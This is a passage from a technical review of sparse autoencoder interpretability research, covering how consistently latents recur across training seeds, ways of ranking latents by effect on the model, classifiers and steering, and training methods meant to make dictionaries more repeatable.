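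Amino-acid detectors are also weak evidence of what the model has learned. Jedryszek and Crook cite earlier work that found hundreds of them with SAEs in a protein model with shuffled weights.

### Zinc sites and a kinase motif

The more interesting latents fire on an amino acid only in a particular context. Four latents in the sample fire on amino acids that hold a zinc atom in place, usually cysteine or histidine. Another fires on the histidine in the HRD motif (histidine–arginine–aspartate), which is part of the active site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules.

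The researchers checked these descriptions against SwissProt, a database of annotated proteins, and against the sequences themselves. About half of the histidines on which the HRD latent fired were in an HRD motif, which is 114 times the rate among all histidines (under 0.5 per cent). The zinc latents fired at annotated zinc sites 6 to 13 times as often as expected by chance. Both comparisons include only the relevant amino acids, so a latent that fired on every histidine would show no enrichment. The model that wrote the descriptions had seen some of the annotations, but excluding the proteins it had seen changed none of the results.

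The stability filter would have discarded all five latents, which had stability scores between 0.21 and 0.41. Yet four of them passed the intruder test, and the fifth, a zinc latent, narrowly failed. Residue precision would have kept the three zinc latents that passed, but not the HRD latent, which fired on fewer than 20 residues, too few for the measure.

These latents do not seem to be different versions of a subspace that every run finds, though many unstable latents in GPT-2 may be. For each of the five, the researchers took up to eight latents from each SAE that fired on the same residues and compared the spaces spanned by their decoder directions. The average overlap between runs was 0.13, where 1 means identical and two random eight-dimensional spaces would overlap by about 0.02. Overlap was higher for amino-acid detectors (0.36) and for latents that failed the intruder test (0.23).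 This is weak evidence against a shared subspace because it comes from only five latents and one way of grouping them.

The broadest detector of each amino acid did recur across runs. In layer 20, 18 amino acids had more than one latent with high residue precision. For each, the latent that fired on the largest share of that amino acid's occurrences was stable, but only 29 of the other 78 latents were. Different runs therefore learn the same general cysteine latent but not the same specialised ones, which include the zinc latents.

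Filtering by stability favours the more abstract latents in GPT-2 but the plainest ones in Boltz-1. Of the 17 Boltz-1 latents that passed the intruder test, ten fired on their amino acid only in certain contexts. Annotations supported the described context for nine of these ten, but the stability filter kept only three.

### Ordering a queue

It is therefore reasonable to examine stable latents first, but instability is a poor reason to discard a latent. Paulo and Belrose found many well-described latents in only one run. The same caution applies when stability is predicted from crowding, and the prediction adds its own errors.

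A researcher who works down a ranked list until the money runs out never examines the latents below that point. It is safer to spend part of the budget on latents drawn at random from the rest. In the Boltz-1 sample, 8 of the 124 unstable latents passed, so judging 30 of them at random would have found about two, for roughly six dollars, and shown that the filter was missing interpretable latents.

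The size of the saving in Boltz-1 is uncertain. The estimate comes from one layer, one judge and 141 latents, and Jedryszek and Crook chose the frequency range after an earlier comparison among more frequent latents had found no benefit. A check without a language model, on 12,204 latents from 21 layers, gave a smaller effect. In a similar frequency range, stable latents were about twice as likely as the average latent to match a known biological concept, but they had no advantage among the most frequently active fifth of all latents. Jedryszek and Crook also did not compare their judge with people, whereas Paulo and Belrose had done so for text.

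Lim and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs, at one layer of each model, and gave every run the same data in the same order, which probably makes latents easier to match. Their threshold of 0.7 is also too loose for some purposes. Li used a rule that required a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 to predict whether removing a latent would have nearly the same effect as removing its match.

Neither study tested whether crowded latents are easier to interpret. The Boltz-1 SAEs are public, so crowding could be computed for the 141 latents with very little compute. If crowding predicts stability there as well as it does in Pythia, the zinc latents would probably rank near the bottom by crowding too.

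## Choosing latents by their effect on the model

A latent can recur in every run and have an accurate description, yet make no difference to what the model writes. Researchers who want to edit a model or explain its outputs therefore also rank latents by their effect.

One method is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set one latent to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The rise in cross-entropy (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) is the latent's ablation importance. Another method is to choose a known concept and rank latents by how much they help a classifier detect it. For steering, amplifying each latent and measuring how the model's output changes makes more sense. The three methods can rank very different latents highest.

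### The most important latents may be the least repeatable

In many models, the latents whose removal has the largest effect depend on the seed, even though removal looks like the most direct test. Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan showed this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token on the middle layers of ten language models, usually with five seeds each, and computed the ablation importance of every live latent. They matched latents between runs by decoder direction, with the usual threshold of 0.7.

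In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run. Fifty latents chosen at random would have included about 27 without a match. Four other models were almost as bad or worse, with 43 to 48 of the top 50 unmatched. The table gives the share of latents with a match in nine of the models:

| Model | Variance along one direction | All live latents | Top 50 | Top 50 after filtering | Top 50 after retraining |
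|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62% | 4% | 96% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 49% | 13% | 87% | 83% |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 47% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 96% | 93.5% |
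| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% |

In the tenth model, Llama-3.1-70B, 38 per cent of the top 50 latents have a match, compared with 56 per cent of all live latents. This brings the number of models that show the reversal to seven out of ten. The exceptions are the two Gemma models, where the most important latents recur more often than the rest, and Pythia-70M, where they recur about as often as the rest. The reversal also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, only 11 per cent of the variance lies along one direction, and 96 per cent of the top 50 latents have a match.

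### Many ways to rebuild one direction

The dominant direction comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. They help create attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. The direction is well defined, but an SAE can reconstruct it in many ways.

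Suppose that an activation is a·v, where v is the dominant direction and a is positive. One latent pointing along v can rebuild it exactly, but so can these two:

d₁ = 0.25v + 0.97u

d₂ = 0.25v − 0.97u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. If both latents have an activation of 2a, the u parts cancel and the v parts add up to a·v. Another run can replace u with a different perpendicular direction and do equally well. Its latents then have a cosine similarity of 0.25², about 0.06, to those of the first run. TopK training doesn't favor either solution, because it limits the number of active latents and not the size of their activations.

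The example also shows why removing such a latent does so much damage. Without d₁, nothing cancels the u part of d₂, and the squared error is 4a², compared with only a² if both latents are removed.

Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned latents tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1 per cent of its live latents, and at most 2.6 per cent of a model's tiles had a match. To test the cancellation explanation, they removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant direction. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage caused by removing the whole latent. A latent can therefore have high ablation importance because removing it upsets a balance between latents, even if it represents nothing useful by itself.

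The dominant direction also inflates explained variance. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If a share w of the variance lies along a direction that the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total.

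### Correcting the ranking

One correction is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. In the seven affected models, between 4 and 39.5 per cent of the top-50 latents had a match before the correction, and between 73 and 99.5 per cent had one after it. The correction also reduced the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 per cent in the other models measured.

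Delisle and Tan got similar results from an existing SAE, without retraining it, by excluding from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine similarity to the dominant direction was 0.01 or more. This excluded 0.7 to 4 per cent of live latents. The remaining top latents have much smaller effects. In GPT-2, removing one of the original top 50 latents raised the cross-entropy by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.013 for one of the top 50 after filtering.

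Latents chosen after filtering are more useful for editing, however. To switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are", the researchers chose five latents from each top 50 and copied their activations from a sentence with a plural subject to one with a singular subject, or the reverse. An edit counted as a success only if changing a different noun had no such effect. With the original rankings, no edits succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After filtering, the success rates were 9, 32 and 4 per cent, and doubling the edit's strength raised them to 49, 73 and 47 per cent. Filtering didn't help in Pythia-160M, where every edit failed, or in Gemma-2-2B, where about 65 per cent succeeded either way.

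Ignoring the first token when measuring the loss may also be enough. In GPT-2, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 5.5 to 70 per cent without changing the SAE. It is unlikely to work as well for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the dominant direction still accounts for 99.7 per cent of the variance after the first token is excluded.

A penalty on the sum of the activations should also discourage tiles. In the example above, the two latents have a total activation of 4a, compared with a for a single aligned latent. Adding this penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The reconstruction error and the number of active latents each changed by less than 1 per cent. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored between 95 and 100 per cent in all eight models tested.

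The penalty did not reduce the dominant direction to one latent. The number of partly aligned latents in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300, but 72 per cent of them now had a match. The 0.01 filter would be a mistake for this SAE because it would discard more than 40 per cent of the dictionary, including many repeatable latents.

### How this fits with the importance of stable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents matter more than unstable ones, and this still holds for typical latents. Tiles can fill the top 50, but they are so rare that they have little effect on an average over random groups.

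Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive rank correlation between importance and recurrence across whole dictionaries, between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model. In GPT-2, 60 per cent of the 300 most important latents had a match, compared with 47 per cent of all live latents. The reversal therefore mainly concerns the very top of the ranking, which is where people who choose latents by importance usually look first.

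After retraining without the dominant direction, the ten most important latents recurred 1.4 to 2 times as often as the average latent. The share of all latents that recurred changed much less in most models and still ranged from 44 to 68 per cent. The correction therefore helps choose better latents but leaves most of the seed dependence in the dictionary.

### Latents with a large share of the activation

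A latent can also be prominent because its activations are large. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) define a latent's dominance as its average share of the total activation on a token. Dominance doesn't measure the latent's effect on the output, because a latent with large activations may write in a direction that later layers hardly use. Zhang and Wang nonetheless describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation.

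The researchers sampled more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. For each latent, a language model wrote a description, and a judge used it to rank three examples by activation. Guessing would be right one time in six. The judge was right 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the others. This suggests that dominant latents are slightly less monosemantic, meaning they are less likely to respond to a single concept.

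The difference is real but small, with a standardised effect size (Cohen's d) of −0.278. Its p-value is below one in ten million mainly because there were so many SAEs, and about a third of them did not show the deficit. The gap was larger for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, at 5 to 6 percentage points, while Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference. It would be unreasonable to discard dominant latents on this evidence, since the judge did almost as well on them as on the rest.

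Tiles probably can't explain the whole gap for TopK. If they make up 1 per cent of a dictionary and all fall in the most dominant quarter, they are 4 per cent of that quarter. Even if the judge got every question about them wrong, the quarter's average would fall by only about 2.5 points.

Redundancy is a more practical concern. Latents in the dominant quarter had about 1.6 times as many close neighbours (cosine similarity of 0.7 or more) in the same dictionary as the average active latent. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent that fired on "the" and another that fired on possessives rarely fired together, but their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction had nearly the same effect on the model's output. The effect of removing only one of two such latents would therefore understate how much the model relies on the direction they share.

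### Latents that help a classifier

For a known concept, the simplest ranking compares a latent's average activation on texts with and without it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, also take into account how much the latent affects a linear classifier that reads the model's activations:

score = (d · P) × (average activation with the concept − average activation without it)

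Let d be the latent's decoder direction and P the classifier's weight vector. If a latent's average activation is 2.0 with the concept and 0.5 without it, and d · P is 0.3, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. A second latent has averages of 5.0 and 1.0 but a d · P of only 0.02, so its score is (5.0 − 1.0) × 0.02 = 0.08. The second latent distinguishes the texts more strongly, but its direction hardly affects the classifier.

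A latent can score high without being relevant to the concept. In one of the paper's tests, the training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier for profession could rely on gender. To find latents to remove from the classifier's input, the researchers took those with the highest scores and picked out the ones that a language model judged unrelated to profession. Removing them improved the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies.

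In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar shortcuts when they ranked latents by difference in average activation on 113 classification tasks. A latent that was active on strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation, identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78. Another identified text written by ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops. The classifiers read only the last token of each text, and in this dataset AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop and human ones with a space.

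Some latents were relevant but narrower than their scores suggested. One detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Unlike a larger sample of the same data, a test on data from another source or in another language can expose both problems.

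A mismatch between a latent's description and the label can also mean that the description is wrong. The best latent for identifying places in Italy had an AUC of 0.99, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Reading the examples is the only way to tell a wrong description from a shortcut.

Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the full-stop shortcut without an SAE by running an ordinary classifier over other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. SAE classifiers beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets. For a known concept, a latent is therefore more useful as a clue to what a classifier has learned than as a replacement for the classifier.

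### From association to intervention

A latent that predicts an output may have little influence on it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, so this latent had been making the correct answer less likely.

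The researchers predicted such effects from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the model's activation moves in each direction. If g is the gradient, d the latent's direction and z the latent's activation, setting the latent to zero should change the output by about −z(d · g), summed over the tokens. One backward pass per prompt gives the estimate for every latent. In four models, the estimate correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer in 91 to 97 per cent of cases where removal had an effect.

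Linear classifiers predicted correctly in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. This looks worse than guessing, partly because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong. The classifiers used only the last token, and many latents fired only on earlier tokens.

Gradient estimates are reliable only for fairly small changes. When the researchers steered with five times a latent's maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half the actual effect for most latents. Gradients don't solve the dominant-direction problem either. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by gradient multiplied by activation and found matches for only 12.5 per cent of the top 50 in GPT-2 and none in Qwen-2.5-7B. Guo and colleagues left out the first token, which probably avoided much of this problem in their experiments.

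### Latents for steering

For steering, Arad and colleagues select latents by their output score, which is high if turning up the latent makes its promoted tokens more likely. They tested this method on the AxBench benchmark, where a language model separately rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

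Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. The paper's claimed two- to threefold improvement is relative to the lower scores that the benchmark's creators had reported for SAEs. The filtered averages cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter. Prompting alone scored about 1.07.

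Wang and colleagues tested whether interpretability predicts success at steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, and compared each SAE's average interpretation score with its average steering score. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65 per cent of the time. The relationship was clearest in the sparsest SAEs and disappeared in those with hundreds of active latents per token. Because the study compared whole SAEs, it doesn't show how well a single latent's interpretation score predicts its effect.

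They then selected latents by the change in token confidence, which doesn't require a list of target tokens. For the k most likely next tokens, let

C = −(1/k) Σ ln p

The researchers compute C before and after amplifying a latent and keep the latents for which it changes most in either direction. They describe a lower C as higher confidence, but when k is above 1, C can rise as the model becomes more confident. For example, if the probabilities of the two most likely tokens change from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.05, C rises from 0.95 to 1.55. The selection still works because it uses only the size of the change.

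| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.5 per cent over the output score, but the averages in its table imply about 30 per cent. Some of this improvement may arise because the researchers tried several subsets of latents and kept the one that steered best for each SAE. A large change in confidence also isn't necessarily the intended one, so the generated text still needs to be tested.

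After selection, the correlation with interpretability was −0.069, and the paper concludes that interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful for the best steering latents. That conclusion is too strong, because this correlation uses the percentage improvement from selection, not the final steering score, and an SAE that already steers well has less room to improve.

Selecting latents for both their meaning and their effect on the model seems more promising. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", then removed those with low output scores. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. The selected latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting.

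Even a latent that promotes the right concept may disturb other behaviour. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tested 300 latents in each of four models to find statistics that predict inconsistent effects and unwanted changes in other latents. Screening latents with these statistics helped on new texts, but the best predictor differed between models, so a cutoff that works on one model needs to be tested again on another.

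## Building dictionaries whose latents recur more often

If too few of the latents of interest recur in a second run, the simplest remedies are to train for longer, lower k, or switch to a more repeatable type of SAE, such as one with an L1 penalty. Researchers have also tried combining several finished dictionaries, constraining the weights, putting the latents in a fixed order, and replacing the encoder. In one well-known case, the reported gain came mostly from how the experiment was set up.

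### Pooling latents from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from latents that had already recurred:

1. Train several SAEs with different seeds.
2. Go through all their latents in order, adding each one to a pool unless the pool already has a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it.
3. Estimate the reappearance probability of each pooled latent from the same SAEs.
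4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest probabilities.
5. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The result of the second step depends on the order of the latents. Suppose latent C has a similarity of 0.75 to both A and B, while A and B have a similarity of 0.3 to each other. If C comes first, only C remains in the pool. Otherwise, A and B remain.

On GPT-2, a few source SAEs provided enough frequently recurring latents to fill most of the new dictionary. After tuning, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary built from the least probable latents did worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens.

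The researchers also compared the pooled dictionary with a standard TopK SAE on four SAEBench tests:

| Test | Standard SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a concept from one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretation score | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading association from a classifier (20 latents) | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Disrupting one concept's classifier but not others (20 latents) | 0.107 | 0.090 |

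Pooling therefore seems to cost little in meaning, although the last score fell by about a sixth.

Merging runs can't fill a whole dictionary with stable latents. About half of the latents in one of these TopK SAEs are stable, and nearly the same ones appear in every run, so merging adds few new ones. The remaining places go to latents that recur only some of the time. In one example, the least repeatable latents selected had a reappearance probability of about 0.3. Tuning then lowered the reappearance probability of some latents further, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that less repeatable directions help reconstruction. Anyone using this method should therefore measure reappearance again after tuning.

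Most of the compute goes to training the source SAEs, each on a billion tokens in this study. Someone who has already trained several SAEs to test for recurrence has done most of that work.

### Constraining the weights

A simpler approach is to penalise large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds the squared size of all encoder and decoder weights to the loss:

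L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

Because the decoder directions are fixed at unit length, the penalty in effect applies only to the encoder. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. Among live latents, the share that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which requires both encoder and decoder to match, rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. The share with a decoder similarity above 0.7 rose from just under 10 per cent to about 50 per cent.

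These are shares of a much smaller dictionary. At k = 40, the penalty reduced live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. About 600 of these would therefore pass the strict rule, compared with at most 330 before, but the number recurring under the looser rule fell from roughly 1,600 to 850. The unregularised SAE was also a weak baseline, since Lim and colleagues found that about 64 per cent of latents were stable in an ordinary TopK SAE with 8,192 latents on nearly the same model.

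The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size. Training an unregularised SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this, but they left that comparison to future work.

The penalty also left fewer latents with a valid description. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE received one, but only 185 of 300 did with the penalty. Among latents with valid descriptions, steering succeeded in 13.0 per cent of trials with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. Counting latents without a valid description as failures would lower the 13.0 per cent to 8.0 per cent, so most of the apparent improvement depends on excluding them.

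Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing how the loss measures errors. Let r be the reconstruction error and Σ the covariance of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The loss is

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

At α = 0, this is the usual squared error. As α approaches 1, errors count for more in directions where the activations vary little. For example, if the variances in two directions are 100 and 1 and λ is negligible, then at α = 1 an error in the second direction adds 100 times as much to the loss as an error of the same size in the first. The rationale was that unstable latents may lie in directions that contribute little to the usual loss. Raising α reduced the share of unstable latents but substantially lowered explained variance.

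Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain each latent's encoder row w and decoder direction d so that w · d = 1. If an activation consists only of z·d and the bias is zero, the latent's score is z(w · d), which equals the correct value z only when w · d is 1. During training, the method takes an unconstrained row a and adds enough of the decoder direction to satisfy the rule:

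w = a + [(1 − a · d)/‖d‖²] d

For example, if d is (1, 0) and a is (0.4, 0.3), the encoder row becomes (1, 0.3). The rule has no setting to tune.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents and k = 20, two runs of the aligned TopK SAE were closer to each other throughout training than two runs of the ordinary one. The method also improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead latents. Dead latents rarely have a match in another run, so having fewer of them may account for some of the gain in agreement. In a test of removing misleading associations from a classifier, the aligned ReLU SAE for Gemma did slightly worse than the ordinary one when about 110 or fewer latents were active.

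The product w · d is also useful for ordinary SAEs, which don't constrain it to equal 1. It correlated at 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in another SAE, and at 0.32 with the latent's interpretation score. A researcher can compute it from one dictionary without running the model on any text.

### Putting latents in a fixed order

In a Matryoshka SAE, the first group of latents must reconstruct the activation by itself, but two latents within a group can swap places without changing the loss. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, remove this freedom by treating every position as the end of a group:

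L = Σ_ℓ p(ℓ) ‖h − ĥ_ℓ‖²

Here ĥ_ℓ is the reconstruction from the active latents among the first ℓ, and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that length. A latent that improves reconstruction on many tokens lowers the loss more when it is near the front, because it contributes to more of these reconstructions. The researchers argue that if the data are sparse sums of fixed directions, and each sum has only one sparse description, this loss recovers the directions in order of frequency.

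The researchers tested the ordered SAE on artificial data with 100 directions in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time. Its matched latents from two seeds had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary SAE and 0.53 to 0.54 for two Matryoshka versions. It also had the lowest reconstruction error, which surprised the researchers. In a second set of simulations, it was only about as repeatable as the other designs and had a higher error.

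On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the ordered SAE's latent order was more consistent between seeds than the Matryoshka SAEs', but its matched latents were less similar on average. Its advantage was confined to the start of the dictionary, and it fell behind the Matryoshka version with random group sizes somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Its reconstruction was also slightly worse, so the researchers compared checkpoints with similar reconstruction errors.

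An ordered dictionary is therefore useful to someone who needs only a few hundred common latents and can take them from the start of the dictionary, but it is a poor choice for finding rare concepts, which tend to come later.

### Solving for the activations

An ordinary encoder predicts all latent activations in one step, and its mistakes affect how training changes the decoder. Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the input activation is (1, 0). If the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the scores are 1 and 0.6. Under plain ReLU, both latents are active and the reconstruction is (1.36, 0.48), although the first latent alone could have reconstructed the input exactly. A trained encoder can learn to avoid this error, but it must use the same weights for every input.

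Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), alternates between finding the activations and updating the dictionary:

1. For each input, find non-negative activations z that minimise ½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i. An algorithm called FISTA does this in about 30 small steps, each of which reduces the error and then shrinks the activations, setting the smallest to zero.
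2. Keep the same active latents but adjust their strengths without the penalty.
3. Hold the activations fixed and update the decoder to reduce the reconstruction error, with an extra penalty on latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

In the example, with λ = 0.1, the first step gives activations of 0.9 and 0. The second step corrects the 0.9 to 1.

Both additions to the basic method matter. On Pythia-160M, the basic method alone left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead, and matched latents from two seeds had an average similarity of 0.29. Adjusting the strengths raised the similarity to 0.84 and eliminated the dead latents, but it left about 3,200 near-duplicates, which can make a dictionary look more repeatable than it is. The full method left no near-duplicates and had an average similarity of 0.81.

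Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six other methods on two image models and two small language models, using three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data. The table shows averages over all settings. "Usable" latents are neither dead nor near-duplicates.

| Method | Similarity of matched decoder directions | Correlation of matched activations | Usable latents |
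|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |

MP-SAE picks latents one at a time to explain what remains of the activation, and iSAE discourages different combinations of latents from producing the same reconstruction. The paper's headline gains for ConSDL, 17.6 per cent for directions and 35.9 per cent for activations, are relative to the average of the six other methods. Against the strongest competitor on each measure, the gains averaged 1.9 and 13.3 per cent. On Pythia-160M, the activation correlation was 0.76 for a ReLU SAE and 0.77 for ConSDL, so the advantage on language models may be small. The researchers also chose the penalty for ConSDL and the ReLU SAE partly by how repeatable the decoder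 directions were, which favours these two methods.

ConSDL reconstructed activations about as well as the other methods, and its latents were about as useful for recognising concepts, but they were often narrower. A ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had separate latents for features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Recurring ConSDL latents were also more likely to split in a larger dictionary. Between 45 and 55 per cent of those in the smallest dictionaries had at least two close matches in the largest, compared with 12 to 37 per cent for ReLU. A latent that recurs across seeds may therefore not recur when the dictionary size changes.

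ConSDL is much slower than TopK. With the largest dictionary on Pythia-160M, training took 10.45 microseconds per token on an H100 processor, compared with 1.05 for TopK. At that rate, training on 500 million tokens takes nearly an hour and a half with ConSDL and nine minutes with TopK, not counting the time to run the language model. Finding the activations for new text took 22 times as long as with TopK. In the time one ConSDL run takes, a researcher could train ten TopK SAEs and pool their latents, and would still have a fast encoder. Choi and colleagues did not compare ConSDL with pooling or test it on models with billions of parameters.

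### Archetypal SAEs

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each latent's decoder direction to lie in the convex hull of the activations, which is the set of points that can be made by averaging activations with non-negative weights. If the only activations were (2, 0) and (0, 2), a decoder direction could be (1, 1), their midpoint, but not (3, 0).

Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would take too much compute, so the researchers first grouped them into 32,000 clusters with the k-means algorithm. The dictionary is then

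D = WC + Λ

Each row of D is a latent and each row of C is a cluster centre. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to one. Λ is a small correction that lets a latent move slightly outside the hull. Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed.

On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched latents from different runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK. This appeared to be a large gain in repeatability, with almost the same explained variance (89.3 and 89.5 per cent).

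In their June 2026 critique, Brzozowski and Chung traced the agreement to the starting dictionary. In the published method, W starts as the identity matrix, so each latent starts exactly at one cluster centre. Since all runs use the same centres, their dictionaries are identical before training. The runs differ in the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data. Ordinary TopK runs also start with different decoders.

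The critique distinguishes stability, which is agreement between two independently trained models at the end of training, from stabilisation, which is the convergence of runs that began in different places towards a common solution. A shared starting dictionary can produce stability without stabilisation.

To test for stabilisation, Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, with random starting values for W and Λ. They measured the average distance (one minus cosine similarity) between nearest counterparts in two runs. This distance fell from about 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK SAEs reached about 0.17. The archetypal runs converged more slowly even though they shared the same cluster centres.

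The researchers then separated the effect of the constraint from that of the starting dictionary. This table gives the distance between one-to-one matches after training, along with the explained variance:

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
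| TopK, started from the shared cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

Runs of an ordinary TopK SAE that started from the cluster centres agreed with each other more than runs of the archetypal SAE did. The agreement therefore did not require the convex-hull constraint, and in these tests the constraint reduced it.

This is strong evidence against the original explanation, but weaker evidence that the constraint can never help. The image test used only photographs of rabbits, the language test used one layer of one model, and the researchers did not search for better settings. Random weights over thousands of cluster centres might also be an unusually bad starting point for this method, because they could place every latent near the average activation. A useful further test would be to compute separate cluster centres for each run from different samples of the data.

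Other teams have also had trouble with archetypal SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction on text, and Choi and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because they could not find stable settings. The original paper also reported that archetypal latents matched the objects in composite images better than TopK latents did. That result does not depend on agreement between runs, and the critique leaves open whether the method has such benefits.

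### Plotting the distance between runs

Researchers can use the same measurement to check any claim that a method makes latents recur, by saving both dictionaries at regular intervals from the first step and plotting the distance between them. If the distance starts high and falls, the plot shows stabilisation, but a distance that stays at zero shows only that the dictionaries started out the same. If the distance is still falling at the end, that suggests longer training would make more latents recur.

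When a paper reports only the final agreement between runs, a reader should check whether the runs started from the same dictionary. This can happen when both runs are initialised with the same cluster centres, draw their starting weights with the same seed, or continue from the same finished SAE.

Two SAEs tuned from the same pooled dictionary start out identical, so their agreement after 2 million tokens would be little evidence that their latents are stable. A proper test would divide the source SAEs into two separate sets, build a pooled dictionary from each, and compare the results. Similarly, some methods train two SAEs together and penalise differences between them. The fair comparison for such a pair is with a second pair trained separately.
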